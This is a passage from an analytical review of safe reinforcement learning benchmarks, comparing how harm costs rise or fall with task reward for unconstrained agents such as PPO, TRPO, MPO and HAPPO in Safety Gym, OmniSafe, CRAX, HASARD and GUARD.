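Except for Racecar, the agents did about as well at level 2 as at level 1. Time in hazards should fall by about 30 percent on the larger floor, according to the floor-area estimate. For Point, this would mean around 34 steps in hazards, leaving about 125 for the vases. This split is only a rough inference, but the increase in cost has no other obvious source.

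### Button and Push

Ray and colleagues describe the jump in cost from level 1 to level 2 as a general trend among unconstrained agents and attribute it to the greater density of unsafe elements. Their plots suggest that the jump occurred mostly in Goal. In Goal, the highest label on the cost axis rises from 80 to 250 for Point, from 80 to 200 for Car and from 120 to 250 for Doggo. In Button, it stays at 150 for Point and at 300 for Car and Doggo. In Push, it rises from 60 to 80 for Point, from 80 to 150 for Car and from 100 to 125 for Doggo.

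In Safety-Gymnasium, the cost in Button was lower at level 2 than at level 1 for three of the five robots. The layout explains why the cost did not jump. Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* lists four buttons, four hazards and four gremlins at level 1, in a square with sides of 3. Level 2 has four buttons, eight hazards and six gremlins, in a square with sides of 3.6. The number of objects per unit of area therefore rises only from 1.33 to 1.39. Buttons are more thinly spread at level 2, and gremlins have nearly the same density.

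Costs in Button were nevertheless high at both levels, especially for Car and Racecar. Car's cost in CarButton1 was 399 per episode, so it was doing something unsafe about 40 percent of the time. Little of that cost can have come from hazards. CarGoal1 has twice as many hazards on a floor of the same size, and Car's total cost there was 59. If the hazards are equally large in both tasks, they would account for perhaps 30 in CarButton1, and the other 370 or so must come from gremlins and wrong buttons.

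The robot's body seems to matter too. In the same task, Point had a cost of 151 and a return of 26, compared with a return of 16 for Car. Racecar, which like Car is harder to steer than Point, had a cost of 343 and a return of only 8.5. A robot that manoeuvres badly near the buttons would press fewer of the right ones and touch more of the wrong ones. OmniSafe's results show the same gap, with a cost of 374 ± 157 for Car and 152 ± 80 for Point.

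Push deserves the least weight of all the Safety-Gymnasium tasks because PPO hardly learned it, with returns between 0.46 and 1.39. On OpenAI's reward scale, delivering the box earns a bonus of 1, plus the reward for moving the box closer, so these agents delivered the box at most about once per episode, and often not at all. The Push costs come mainly from robots that moved around without making much progress on the task.

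The costs also vary erratically. Between levels 1 and 2, they rose from 48 to 139 for Ant and from 58 to 214 for Racecar, but fell from 181 to 47 for Car and from 58 to 43 for Point. Doggo's cost is exactly 32.70 at both levels, which may be a copying error. Chance could produce changes this large, because a single episode in which the robot is stuck inside a hazard the whole time adds 100 to a ten-episode average.

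### Spreads, shared runs and missing detail

OmniSafe's standard deviations show how uncertain the navigation costs are. In PointGoal1, the standard deviation of the cost is 64 percent of the average, while for return it is 21 percent. In PointGoal2, the figures are 55 and 10 percent. The harm the agents caused therefore varied much more than their performance on the task. Random layouts produce some of this variation, since a few episodes will have hazards directly in the robot's path. But we would also expect it if training determines the return but not the cost.

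In PointGoal1, PPO's average cost is 55.7, with a standard deviation of 35.6. One standard deviation below the average is a cost of about 20, so PPO probably met the limit of 25 in some evaluations. If the standard deviation describes ten independent evaluations, the standard error is 35.6/√10, or about 11, and the average is between two and three standard errors above the limit. We can therefore be reasonably confident that PPO's average cost exceeds the limit in PointGoal1, and much more confident in PointGoal2 and the velocity tasks. In HumanoidVelocity, the cost hardly varies, at 960 ± 7.

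Safety Gym uses three seeds, and OmniSafe's example script for rerunning its benchmark uses five. These are too few for a difference such as 48 against 56 in PointGoal1 to be meaningful.

The agreement between Ji and colleagues and OmniSafe is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the two benchmarks appear to share some runs. In all six velocity tasks, PPO's cost in Ji and colleagues' main table equals OmniSafe's divided by 25, to the last printed digit. In PointGoal2, both report a cost of 159.28. The Safety Gym results are independent of these, but they can confirm only the general pattern because the robots differ slightly between the suites.

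Scores can also differ between versions of the same task. The velocity thresholds changed between the first and second releases of those environments, with Hopper's rising from 0.37 to 0.74, Swimmer's rising from 0.05 to 0.23, and Humanoid's falling from 2.35 to 1.41. A Swimmer whose average velocity is 0.12 is under the current threshold most of the time but would have been over the old one for much of the episode. OmniSafe labels its velocity results as coming from the newer version.

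The most serious gap in all three sets of results is the lack of a cost breakdown by element, since each gives only one total per task. Safety Gym's simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element at every step, but Ray and colleagues analysed only the combined cost. The totals therefore can't show directly whether unconstrained agents learned to avoid pillars while still hitting vases. The estimates above, of about 125 steps for vases in PointGoal2 and about 370 for gremlins and wrong buttons in CarButton1, rely on comparisons between tasks. Anyone could check them by rerunning the agents and logging the separate costs.

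## Whether cost rose as reward rose

Final scores don't show whether harm grew along with task performance. One can find out by following an agent through training or by comparing unconstrained agents that ended with different returns in the same task. The two comparisons give different answers. In the velocity and Circle tasks, cost rose greatly as agents learned. In Goal and Button, cost seems to have reached roughly its final level early in training. Among agents that had learned these tasks, those with higher returns often caused slightly less harm.

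### How cost changed during training

Ray and colleagues plot return, episodic cost and cost rate against training steps for all 18 Safety Gym environments. The first point on each curve comes from an untrained policy, because every algorithm gathers a full epoch of data before it first updates the network. The paper's tables cover only the end of training, so the cost of an untrained policy can only be estimated roughly from the plots.

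An untrained Car caused almost no harm, while an untrained Point or Doggo caused some in its first epoch. The cost-rate axis includes zero in all six Car environments but starts above zero in the 12 Point and Doggo environments, where the lowest label is between 0.01 and 0.05. The cost rate averages over everything since training began, so it can be close to zero only if the agent has incurred almost no cost from the start. The robots' designs make this difference plausible. Random commands to Car's two wheels probably leave it near where it started. Point has a separate control for driving, and Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that random actions would keep it upright and "generate some travel".

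The plots also indicate how quickly cost built up. In PointGoal1, the highest labels are 80 for episodic cost and 0.08 for cost rate. If cost had climbed steadily from 0 to 80 over the whole run, it would have averaged 40 and the cost rate would have ended at 0.04. The running average instead came close to the peak cost, so cost must have been near its peak for most of the time up to then. The labels match in this way in 12 of the 18 environments, including five of the six with Car. Car's cost must have gone from almost nothing to near its peak in a small part of the run.

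Doggo took longer to reach high costs. Outside the Button task, the highest label on its cost-rate axis corresponds to only 60 to 83 percent of the highest label on its cost axis, as one might expect of a robot that first has to learn to walk. These comparisons are approximate because the axis labels are widely spaced. Each axis also covers five algorithms, although the highest curves probably belong to unconstrained agents.

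Two studies give firmer numbers for PPO, each at a different stage of training. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO for 1 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds per task (*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Ji and colleagues report PPO's scores on the same tasks after 10 million steps.

| Task | Return, 1 million steps | Return, 10 million steps | Cost, 1 million steps | Cost, 10 million steps |
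|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 45 | 5,900 | 1.4 | 944 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 1,671 | 7,014 | 151 | 933 |
| HopperVelocity | 491 | 2,378 | 135 | 543 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 506 | 9,118 | 1.3 | 960 |
| RacecarCircle1 | 35 | 82 | 194 | 397 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 | 26.3 | 51 | 48 |
| CarButton1 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 333 | 399 |
| PointPush1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 53 | 58 |

In the first five tasks, return and cost both rose steeply. Ant and Humanoid started with almost no cost and ended above the speed threshold nearly all the time. In the last three tasks, neither return nor cost changed much. The PointGoal1 agent learned to reach goals within the first tenth of training, and by then it was already in hazards for about 50 steps per episode. Another 9 million training steps didn't make it more or less harmful, which fits the expectation that hazard cost levels off once a robot travels steadily. Cost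 didn't clearly fall in any of the eight tasks.

The two columns come from different groups' runs, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The Ant agent with a return of 45 also performed unusually poorly. Three constrained agents in the same study had returns above 1,500 after the same number of steps. A better PPO agent would probably have started exceeding the threshold sooner.

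The table also omits the first million steps, when the navigation agents did most of their learning. OmniSafe releases raw data and detailed logs from its training runs, so a reader could compute the full relation between return and cost over time.

### The exposure problem

Rising cost doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has become more careless. A robot that cannot yet move touches very little. Once it learns to move, it will meet more hazards even if it treats each one exactly as before. The cost of an episode is the product of two quantities:

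cost = exposure × cost per unit of exposure

Exposure could be the distance the robot travels or the time it stays upright. Training can raise either or both, and a plot of total cost doesn't show which.

Neither suite reports distance travelled. Return is a rough substitute in tasks that reward movement, and Hopper is a useful example because its episodes end when it falls. Between the 1-million-step agent and the 10-million-step agent, Hopper's cost quadrupled from 135 to 543. Its return rose almost fivefold, from 491 to 2,378. The cost per unit of return was therefore

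135 / 491 ≈ 0.27 after 1 million steps

543 / 2,378 ≈ 0.23 after 10 million steps

The later agent incurred slightly less cost per unit of reward. A Hopper that stays upright longer collects more reward and also spends more steps above the speed threshold, even if it hops no faster. Longer episodes could therefore explain most of the increase in its cost.

This kind of exposure can't explain the result for Ant. Ant's cost per unit of return rose about fivefold, from roughly 0.03 to 0.16, probably because it crossed the speed threshold in between.

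The ratio of cost to return is only useful for comparing agents in the same task, because reward has a different scale in each. It is also unreliable when return is close to zero. In PointPush1, the agent trained for 1 million steps had a cost of 75 per unit of return only because its return was almost zero.

The time an agent spends in hazards hardly depends on its speed, so learning to travel should raise hazard cost once, early in training, and have little effect after that. The early jump in Car's cost in Safety Gym seems to fit this pattern.

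A robot that has learned to drive breaks more vases than one that can't, and the harm is just as real if it comes from greater exposure. But in that case, the increase is little evidence that training on reward made the robot less careful, because the untrained robot wasn't being careful to begin with.

A researcher with recorded paths could separate the two effects for hazards, because hazards don't affect the robot's movement. The researcher could take a recorded path, redraw the hazards at random under the same placement rules, and count how many of its steps would have fallen inside them. If the real cost matched the average over many redrawn layouts, the robot was ignoring hazards. A lower real cost would mean it was avoiding them to some extent.

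Cost curves also don't show how cost accumulates within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that episodic cost and cost rate treat one long stay in an unsafe area the same as many brief entries. They illustrate this with two paths of similar total cost, one with at most eight consecutive unsafe steps and the other with at most three. Their alternative measure takes the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each episode, divides it by the episode's length, keeps the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages over batches. They calculate it separately for each third of training, so that good behaviour late in training doesn't obscure early violations. They applied it only to constrained agents, but the objection holds for unconstrained ones too. A PointGoal1 agent with a cost of 48 may have crossed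 a dozen hazards for four steps each or stayed in one hazard for 48 steps.

Long stays in hazards may matter. Milosevic and colleagues also examined fully trained agents that used soft actor-critic (SAC), another unconstrained algorithm. In PointGoal1, these agents incurred cost in only 13 percent of episodes. Their average cost across all episodes was 4.2, on a scale that gives later steps less weight and has a maximum of 100. If all of that cost came from the 13 percent, those episodes averaged about 32, roughly what a robot would incur by spending a third of its time in hazards and far more than it would incur by driving quickly across a few of them. Whether PPO's cost has the same pattern is unknown. If it does, average cost could rise during training because a few more episodes include long stays, rather than because the robot's driving changes in general.

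### PPO and TRPO in Safety Gym

Comparing algorithms after training is another way to test whether cost rises with return. The table gives the Safety Gym averages over the six environments for each robot. Ray and colleagues express TRPO's results relative to PPO's, so PPO's value is 1 in every column.

| Robot | TRPO's return | TRPO's excess cost at the end | TRPO's cost rate over all of training |
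|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.436 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Car | 1.158 | 0.909 | 1.017 |
| Doggo | 0.688 | 1.513 | 1.029 |

For all three robots, whichever of TRPO and PPO earned more return exceeded the cost limit by less. That was TRPO for Point and Car, and PPO for Doggo. If earning more reward generally required more harm, we would expect the algorithm with the higher return to exceed the limit by more.

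Two of these averages, including Point's return, probably depend heavily on a few environments. OmniSafe tested four Point tasks, none of them Push, and TRPO's return in those was on average only 8 percent higher than PPO's. If TRPO's lead was similar in Safety Gym's Goal and Button tasks, it must have earned about 2.15 times as much as PPO in the two Push tasks to bring the average up to 1.436. Push returns are small, so modest absolute differences produce large ratios.

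The other is Doggo's excess cost. The normalised score divides an algorithm's excess over the limit of 25 by PPO's excess, so it becomes very sensitive when PPO's cost is only slightly above 25. Suppose that in one Doggo task PPO had a cost of 35 and TRPO had 60. Their excesses would be 10 and 35, so TRPO would score 3.5 although its cost was only 1.7 times as high. If TRPO scored 1.1 in the other five tasks, its average would be 1.5, close to the published figure. Something like this may well have happened in Push, where PPO's Doggo agents in Safety-Gymnasium had a cost of only 33.

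The cost rate is a plain ratio and doesn't have this problem. TRPO's and PPO's cost rates over all of training differed by at most 3 percent, even though TRPO's final return ranged from 31 percent below PPO's to 44 percent above it. The total harm during training hardly depended on which of the two algorithms learned the task better.

### Four algorithms in OmniSafe

OmniSafe includes two more unconstrained algorithms. Plain policy gradient updates the network in the direction estimated from its data to raise return, with no special limit on how far the policy moves. Natural policy gradient rescales that direction as TRPO does, but lacks TRPO's check that keeps each update within bounds.

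The four algorithms form six pairs to compare on each task. The table's two right-hand columns show the number of pairs in which the algorithm with the higher return also had the higher cost, and the number in which it had the lower cost.

| Task | Range of returns | Range of costs | More return, more cost | More return, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 5,292 to 6,027 | 896 to 958 | 4 | 2 |
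| HalfCheetahVelocity | 5,188 to 6,922 | 734 to 919 | 3 | 3 |
| HopperVelocity | 2,047 to 3,218 | 448 to 882 | 6 | 0 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 7,002 to 9,116 | 718 to 960 | 4 | 2 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 77 to 125 | 107 to 177 | 5 | 1 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 4,832 to 6,240 | 867 to 915 | 3 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.4 to 27.2 | 46 to 201 | 2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | 25.2 to 26.2 | 159 to 205 | 2 | 4 |
| CarGoal1 (one pair tied on cost) | 33.4 to 36.6 | 56 to 58 | 1 | 4 |
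| CarGoal2 | 29.4 to 32.2 | 179 to 210 | 4 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | 27.0 to 32.0 | 124 to 152 | 0 | 6 |
| PointButton2 | 25.9 to 28.8 | 154 to 170 | 4 | 2 |
| CarButton1 | 17.5 to 22.2 | 334 to 374 | 0 | 6 |
| CarButton2 | 18.1 to 21.4 | 313 to 350 | 0 | 6 |

In the velocity tasks, higher return came with higher cost in 25 of 36 pairs. In the navigation tasks, higher return came with higher cost in only 13 of 48 pairs and with lower cost in 34. The Button tasks account for much of the difference. In three of the four, the ranking by cost was the exact reverse of the ranking by return, which would happen in one task out of 24 if return and cost were unrelated.

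In Button, higher return went with lower cost, and not simply because one algorithm was better at everything. PPO had the lowest return and the highest cost in CarButton1, but the highest return and the lowest cost in CarButton2. A plausible reason for the link is skill at steering near the buttons, which would also explain why Point did better than Car in this task.

However, most differences between agents are small compared with the spreads. In CarButton1, for example, PPO's cost was 374 ± 157 and natural policy gradient's was 334 ± 67. The six pairs in each task also come from only four agents, so they are far from independent.

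In all eight navigation tasks, the cost spreads for policy gradient and PPO are more than twice those for natural policy gradient and TRPO. Natural policy gradient and TRPO may produce more consistent agents, but the same pattern would appear if some of the spreads measured variation between single episodes and others measured variation between averages. The spreads are therefore a weak basis for judging which algorithm is more predictable.

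Taken at face value, PointGoal1 is the clearest case of two agents doing a task about equally well with very different amounts of harm. Policy gradient had a return of 26.2 ± 3.4 and a cost of 201 ± 80, while TRPO had a return of 27.2 ± 0.4 and a cost of 46 ± 11. Policy gradient's cost was more than four times TRPO's, but their returns differed by only 4 percent.

Policy gradient's cost of 201 in PointGoal1 is suspicious, though. It is almost the same as its cost in PointGoal2, which was 205, whereas the other three algorithms' costs were about three to four times as high at level 2 as at level 1. It is also well above 112, the estimated cost for a robot that spreads its time evenly over the floor. A robot that ignored hazards should have a cost at or below that estimate, so policy gradient's robot would have had to linger in hazards while still reaching as many goals as the others. In CarGoal1,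 policy gradient's cost was an unremarkable 57. The agent may have behaved oddly in PointGoal1, or the published number may be wrong. Without that number, the costs in PointGoal1 range from 46 to 58, and the algorithms hardly differ in reward or harm.

### An agent that learns from stored experience

PPO and TRPO learn only from their most recent batch of data. Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) is off-policy, meaning it stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it usually needs fewer steps. Milosevic and colleagues trained unconstrained MPO alongside PPO on their eight tasks, again for 1 million steps with five seeds. The ± values here are confidence intervals.

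MPO earned more return than PPO in seven of the eight tasks, with varied effects on cost:

- In AntVelocity, HalfCheetahVelocity and HopperVelocity, cost was much higher as well. HalfCheetah's return was 8,654 compared with PPO's 1,671, and its cost was 979 compared with 151.
- In HumanoidVelocity, MPO's return was almost five times PPO's, but both had a cost of only about 1. Neither agent had learned to move fast enough to exceed the threshold regularly.
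- In PointGoal1, return was 28.0 compared with 25.2, and cost was 56.5 ± 9.1 compared with 50.6 ± 6.1, a difference well within the uncertainty.
- In CarButton1, return was 26.0 compared with 16.8, while cost was lower, at 250 ± 46 compared with 333 ± 25. MPO's cost per unit of return was about half of PPO's.
- In PointPush1, MPO's return was 6.3 compared with 0.7, and its cost was 36 compared with 53, although the intervals for cost overlap.

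The exception was RacecarCircle1, where MPO had a return of only 1.1 and a cost of 10.8, while PPO had a return of 35 and a cost of 194. MPO had failed to learn to drive around the circle, so ranking the agents by cost alone would make it look misleadingly safe.

CarButton1 is the most informative of these results, because MPO was much better at the task than PPO and their cost intervals don't overlap. An agent trained on reward alone became considerably less harmful by becoming more skilled, though its cost was still ten times the limit.

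### MAPPO and HAPPO

The multi-agent velocity tasks also allow a comparison of MAPPO and HAPPO. HAPPO updates the agents in a team one after another, so that each update can take the earlier ones into account. Ji and colleagues report that HAPPO achieved higher rewards than MAPPO in all eight tasks, with an increase in average cost. The table lists the absolute scores from their paper's appendix, in order of HAPPO's gain in return.

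| Body and number of agents | HAPPO's gain in return | MAPPO's cost | HAPPO's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, two agents | 179% | 159 | 430 |
| Walker2d, two agents | 55% | 575 | 842 |
| Swimmer, two agents | 30% | 102 | 267 |
| Ant, two agents | 26% | 894 | 978 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 11% | 976 | 943 |
| HalfCheetah, six agents | 9% | 981 | 944 |
| Ant, four agents | 7% | 950 | 859 |
| Hopper, three agents | 4% | 565 | 551 |

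The remark is true of the average cost over the eight tasks, which rose from 650 to 727, but not of every task. HAPPO had higher return and lower cost in four of them. The average still rose because the increases in cost were much larger than the decreases.

HAPPO's cost was higher than MAPPO's on every task where its return was at least 26 percent higher, and slightly lower where the gain was 11 percent or less. This pattern would be expected if cost rises steeply around the speed threshold and then levels off. MAPPO's Humanoid and Swimmer teams were mostly below the threshold, so a faster team could incur much more cost. Its HalfCheetah teams already exceeded the threshold at more than 97 percent of steps, so a faster team could add little. Hopper doesn't fit this explanation, since its cost was far from the maximum under both algorithms, but the difference of 13 steps is too small to require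 an explanation.

### Where return predicts cost

In the velocity tasks, return is a good guide to whether an agent is harmful at all, but not to which of two fast agents is worse. For HalfCheetah, returns of 1,671, 5,188 and 8,654 came with costs of 151, 897 and 979. The first increase in return multiplied cost by six, and the second raised it by only 9 percent. Humanoid's cost stayed at about 1 while return rose from 506 to 2,395, but it was 834 for an agent with a return of 7,002. Hopper is the exception, because all four of OmniSafe's algorithms rank in the same order by return and by cost.

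Cost also rose with reward in Circle, though there is much less evidence for this. PPO's return and cost both roughly doubled between 1 million and 10 million steps, and MPO, which barely drove, incurred almost no cost.

In Goal, return predicts very little about cost once the robot can drive. Apart from the suspect policy gradient result, six sets of PointGoal1 agents from three sources had returns between 25 and 28 and costs between 46 and 58, with no consistent relationship between the two. The level of the task predicts cost far better than return does.

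Button is the only task in which higher return fairly reliably goes with lower cost. The seven sets of unconstrained CarButton1 agents in these studies range from a return of 15.7 and a cost of 399 to a return of 26.0 and a cost of 250, and only PPO's 1-million-step result clearly doesn't fit this pattern. Push may behave similarly, but PPO did so badly at it that the comparison mostly reflects whether the robot can push a box at all.

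These comparisons do not establish whether pursuing reward causes or prevents harm. The algorithms differ in several ways at once, including how much data they reuse, how far they change the policy at each update and how well they were tuned. Some factors also affect both return and cost. Speed tends to raise both in a velocity task, while accurate steering raises return and reduces collisions in Button. The same reward function could produce a positive correlation, a negative one or none, depending on which of these factors varies more among the agents.

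A correlation across algorithms need not match what happens within one training run. Car agents in Safety Gym went from almost no cost to a high cost as they learned to move, yet among fully trained Car agents, TRPO had higher return and lower excess cost than PPO. Both results can hold because learning to drive at all can affect cost differently from learning to drive a little better. To isolate the effect of the reward, a researcher would have to keep the algorithm, robot and floor the same and change only what the agent is rewarded or penalised for.

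## The same test in other simulated environments

Researchers have repeated the test in at least three other suites. The pattern recurred in two of them, CRAX and HASARD, where unconstrained agents learned most of the tasks and usually exceeded the cost limit, often by several times. In GUARD, most unconstrained agents would have met Safety Gym's limit of 25. The differences come largely from how often the rewarded behaviour leads the agent to incur a cost, and from how large a cost each designer assigned.

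### CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) present a suite of eight tasks that runs far faster than Safety-Gymnasium because it uses a graphics processor. The speed let them train each agent for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the Point and Car agents in Safety Gym. They used ten seeds per task, averaged the final scores over 128 episodes and kept the cost limit of 25.

Four of the tasks (Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity) are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and four are new. In Reach, a two-link arm reaches for a target among flat hazards. In Lift, a six-legged robot walks forward while keeping certain feet off the floor. In Height, a humanoid moves forward under a height limit. In Pathway, a two-legged walker follows a path with zones it should not step in. The table lists PPO's scores at levels 1, 2 and 3.

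| Task | Steps per episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1,000 | 36.6, 30.0, 25.7 | 100, 97, 193 |
| Point Push | 2,000 | 64.5, 54.6, 49.5 | 228, 368, 461 |
| Point Circle | 1,000 | 127.0, 127.2, 127.5 | 45, 99, 99 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 2,000 | 5,376, 5,966, 2,583 | 1,153, 1,245, 607 |
| Reacher Reach | 200 | 206, 204, 206 | 85, 74, 106 |
| Spider Lift | 500 | 16.8, 17.0, 15.6 | 60, 59, 136 |
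| Humanoid Height | 1,000 | 5,230, 3,532, 3,868 | 20, 52, 54 |
| Walker Pathway | 2,000 | 8,262, 10,434, 11,025 | 15, 22, 37 |

PPO exceeded the limit in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and level. It hardly learned the Push task in Safety-Gymnasium, but here it did learn to push the block, and its cost was still at least nine times the limit. From level 1 to level 3, the cost doubled while the return fell by about a quarter. The main change between those levels is that the goal moves faster, so the robot probably has to chase it across more hazards.

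The Velocity result is less surprising. CRAX's level 1 speed limit for Humanoid is 1.41, the same as in Safety-Gymnasium, so an agent trained without safety constraints is again almost certain to incur a high cost.

In CRAX's Point Goal, the cost of a step inside a round hazard is highest at the centre and zero at the edge, so a total cost of 100 does not mean 100 unsafe steps. Level 3 adds square hazards, which give the full cost everywhere inside, so part of the jump in cost at that level may come from how cost is calculated.

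### Two plotted episodes

Tomilin and colleagues also plot the path of a PPO agent through one episode of Point Goal at level 1. The robot reaches 33 goals and drives straight through the hazards between them, as we would expect from the reward function. Cost totals alone can't show this behavior. But the researchers chose this single episode as an illustration.

The second plot shows Point Circle at level 3, where the PPO agent orbits outside the boundary for the entire episode. Its average cost was only 99 over 1,000 steps, so each step out of bounds apparently adds about 0.1.

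The geometry supports this reading. If CRAX kept Safety Gym's circle radius of 1.5, the two boundary lines at level 1, each 1.125 from the centre, put 46 percent of the lap out of bounds. An agent that ignored them would have an expected cost of 46, and PPO's cost was 45. At levels 2 and 3, the boundary is a square that fits entirely inside the circle, so the whole lap is out of bounds and the expected cost is 100. PPO's cost was 99 at both levels. PPO seems to have driven as if the boundary weren't there, even though its level 1 cost looks mild next to the hundreds in Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks.

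### Where PPO stayed under the limit

PPO, which trained on reward alone, met the benchmark's safety limit in Walker Pathway at levels 1 and 2 and in Humanoid Height at level 1. Tomilin and colleagues note that the limit is not binding in the two level 1 tasks, so an agent can pursue reward freely and still satisfy it. PPO had the highest return of all the agents that met the limit in Height at level 1 and Pathway at level 2.

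These results don't show that PPO learned to avoid harm. In Pathway, the zones have no physical effect on the walker's feet. From level 1 upward, the largest gap between zones shrinks from 6 metres to 4 and then 2, while PPO's cost rises from 15 to 22 and then 37. The cost would also rise for a walker that ignored the zones, because it would step in more of them as they became denser.

The cost function is also lenient, because cost rises with the square of how deep a foot lands in a zone. A foot halfway between edge and centre incurs only a quarter of the maximum. Pathway also assigns a cost to falling, but a fall ends the episode and forfeits later reward, so PPO's reward objective already favours staying upright.

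In Humanoid Height, the reward depends on forward speed and not on how tall the humanoid stands, so the humanoid can earn reward with a low or a high gait. Training on reward alone doesn't determine which one it learns. Tomilin and colleagues also trained unconstrained SAC on four level 1 tasks, including this one, and it exceeded the limit in all four. Whether an agent was safe in Humanoid Height therefore depended on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

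### HASARD

The robots in CRAX still resemble those in the older suites, but in *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) moved the test to the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent sees only first-person images. They trained agents for 500 million steps with five seeds on six tasks, each with its own cost limit. The table gives PPO's level 1 scores and approximate limits, inferred from the costs at which the constrained agents settled.

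| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost | PPO's return | PPO's cost | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | delivering weapons | carrying too much weight | 9.7 | 109 | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | collecting items | standing on lava | 51.6 | 173 | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | collecting health items | picking up harmful items | 50.8 | 52 | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | killing enemies with rockets | killing neutral characters | 78.6 | 41 | 5 |
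| Precipice Plunge | descending into a cave | damage from falls | 243.4 | 476 | 50 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | blowing up barrels | harming neutral characters or itself | 29.7 | 14 | 5 |

PPO exceeded the limit in all six tasks, by a factor of roughly two to ten. Tomilin and colleagues describe its level 1 training curves as an upper bound on reward and cost among the PPO-based agents they compared.

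In Precipice Plunge, PPO did almost as much harm as the task allows. The agent earns 0.05 per unit of depth, so a return of 243.4 means that it descended about 4,868 units. A fall costs 0.1 health points for every unit beyond the first 96. One uninterrupted fall to the bottom would therefore cost

(4,868 − 96) × 0.1 ≈ 477

PPO's average cost was 475.6. A map of where the agent went, made after 100 million steps, also shows it plunging straight down.

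The cave has a staircase with steps of 24 units, so an agent can walk to the bottom without damage and earn the same total reward as it would by jumping. But jumping is faster, and with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, reward that arrives 100 decisions later counts for about 37 percent as much. Safety therefore competes with early reward, and training with PPO sacrificed nearly all the safety, much as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

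Volcanic Venture is less extreme. Lava covers 60 percent of the floor at level 1, and an agent standing on it loses one health point per step. PPO's cost of 173 implies that it stood on lava for about 8 percent of a 2,100-step episode. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO as neglecting the lava, and their map shows it circling the area to collect items. But an agent that spread its time evenly over the floor would have lost far more health. PPO may have stayed on the platforms because they were easier to move between, or jumped over much of the lava.

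In Collateral Damage, PPO performed worse and did more harm at the higher level. It killed 79 enemies and 41 neutral characters per episode at level 1, but 35 enemies and 84 neutral characters at level 3. Level 3 has fewer enemies and more neutral characters, who are also easier to kill, and it places all of them further away, so a rocket aimed at an enemy is more likely to kill a neutral character.

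Tomilin and colleagues also trained unconstrained TRPO at level 1. In three tasks, PPO earned more than TRPO and caused more harm, but the cost per unit of return was nearly the same for both: 1.03 and 1.06 in Remedy Rush, 0.52 and 0.55 in Collateral Damage, and 0.48 and 0.45 in Detonator's Dilemma. PPO did more harm in these tasks mainly because it was more active overall. In Armament Burden and Volcanic Venture, TRPO earned less than PPO but had a higher cost. The two were almost equal in Precipice Plunge.

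### When harm interrupts the task

HASARD has a second version of each task in which unsafe behaviour has severe consequences within the game. This version tests whether an unconstrained agent avoids harm when harm limits the reward it can earn.

In the ordinary version of Armament Burden, an overloaded agent only slows down, but in the severe version it loses every weapon it is carrying. PPO learned to leave the heavier weapons alone in the severe version, even though its training signal contained no cost. Each overload there adds a cost of 10, and PPO's average cost was 0.70, so it overloaded itself about once in 14 episodes. Its return was 14.0, compared with 9.7 in the ordinary version.

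PPO did not learn to avoid harm in Precipice Plunge. When the first damaging fall ended the episode, PPO kept jumping, and its return dropped from 243 to 38. A constrained agent that learned to climb down the stairs safely earned 194. PPO could therefore have earned much more reward by taking the stairs, but it did not learn to do so. An incentive to avoid harm helps only if the agent discovers the safer behaviour during training.

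### GUARD

The lowest costs are in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a suite from Carnegie Mellon University. Its unconstrained agent is TRPO, trained with two seeds per task. The table gives results for nine robots in a Goal task with eight hazards. The last column shows results with the hazards replaced by "ghosts", dangerous areas that move slowly towards the robot.

| Robot | Return | Final cost | Cost per 1,000 steps over all of training | Final cost with ghosts |
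|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Swimmer | 31.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 13.6 |
| Ant | 59.4 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Walker | 56.7 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Humanoid | 11.7 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Hopper | 32.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| Six-joint arm | 4.4 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 49.0 |
| Drone | 19.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

All nine robots would meet a limit of 25 with ordinary hazards, seven would with ghosts, and eight would in Push with eight hazards. But Zhao and colleagues set the limit for their constrained agents at zero, which TRPO exceeded in every test.

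Point's return in GUARD is close to that of OmniSafe's TRPO agent in PointGoal1, which also has eight hazards, but its cost is about a sixth as high. GUARD may use a different cost rule. It builds on Safety Gym's code, and under the graded rule described earlier, a robot that spread its time evenly over PointGoal1 would incur only about 7 per episode. A larger floor or smaller hazards would also lower the cost. GUARD's low figures are therefore weak evidence that its agents drove more carefully. Two of its constrained agents reduced Point's cost to between 2 and 3 with nearly the same return or better, so much of the harm under TRPO was avoidable.

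The figures for all of training suggest that cost didn't rise much as the agents learned to reach more goals. Assuming full 1,000-step episodes, six of the nine robots ended with a lower cost than their average over training, and the two arms improved most. PointGoal1 also showed no steady rise in cost.

The ghosts made less difference than Zhao and colleagues suggest. They report that TRPO's cost rose significantly for every robot, but in their own scores it fell slightly for Point and barely changed for Walker and Drone. In their formula, a ghost stops moving once it comes within a set distance of the robot, which may explain why ghosts don't add much cost for robots that keep moving.

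### How independent the suites are

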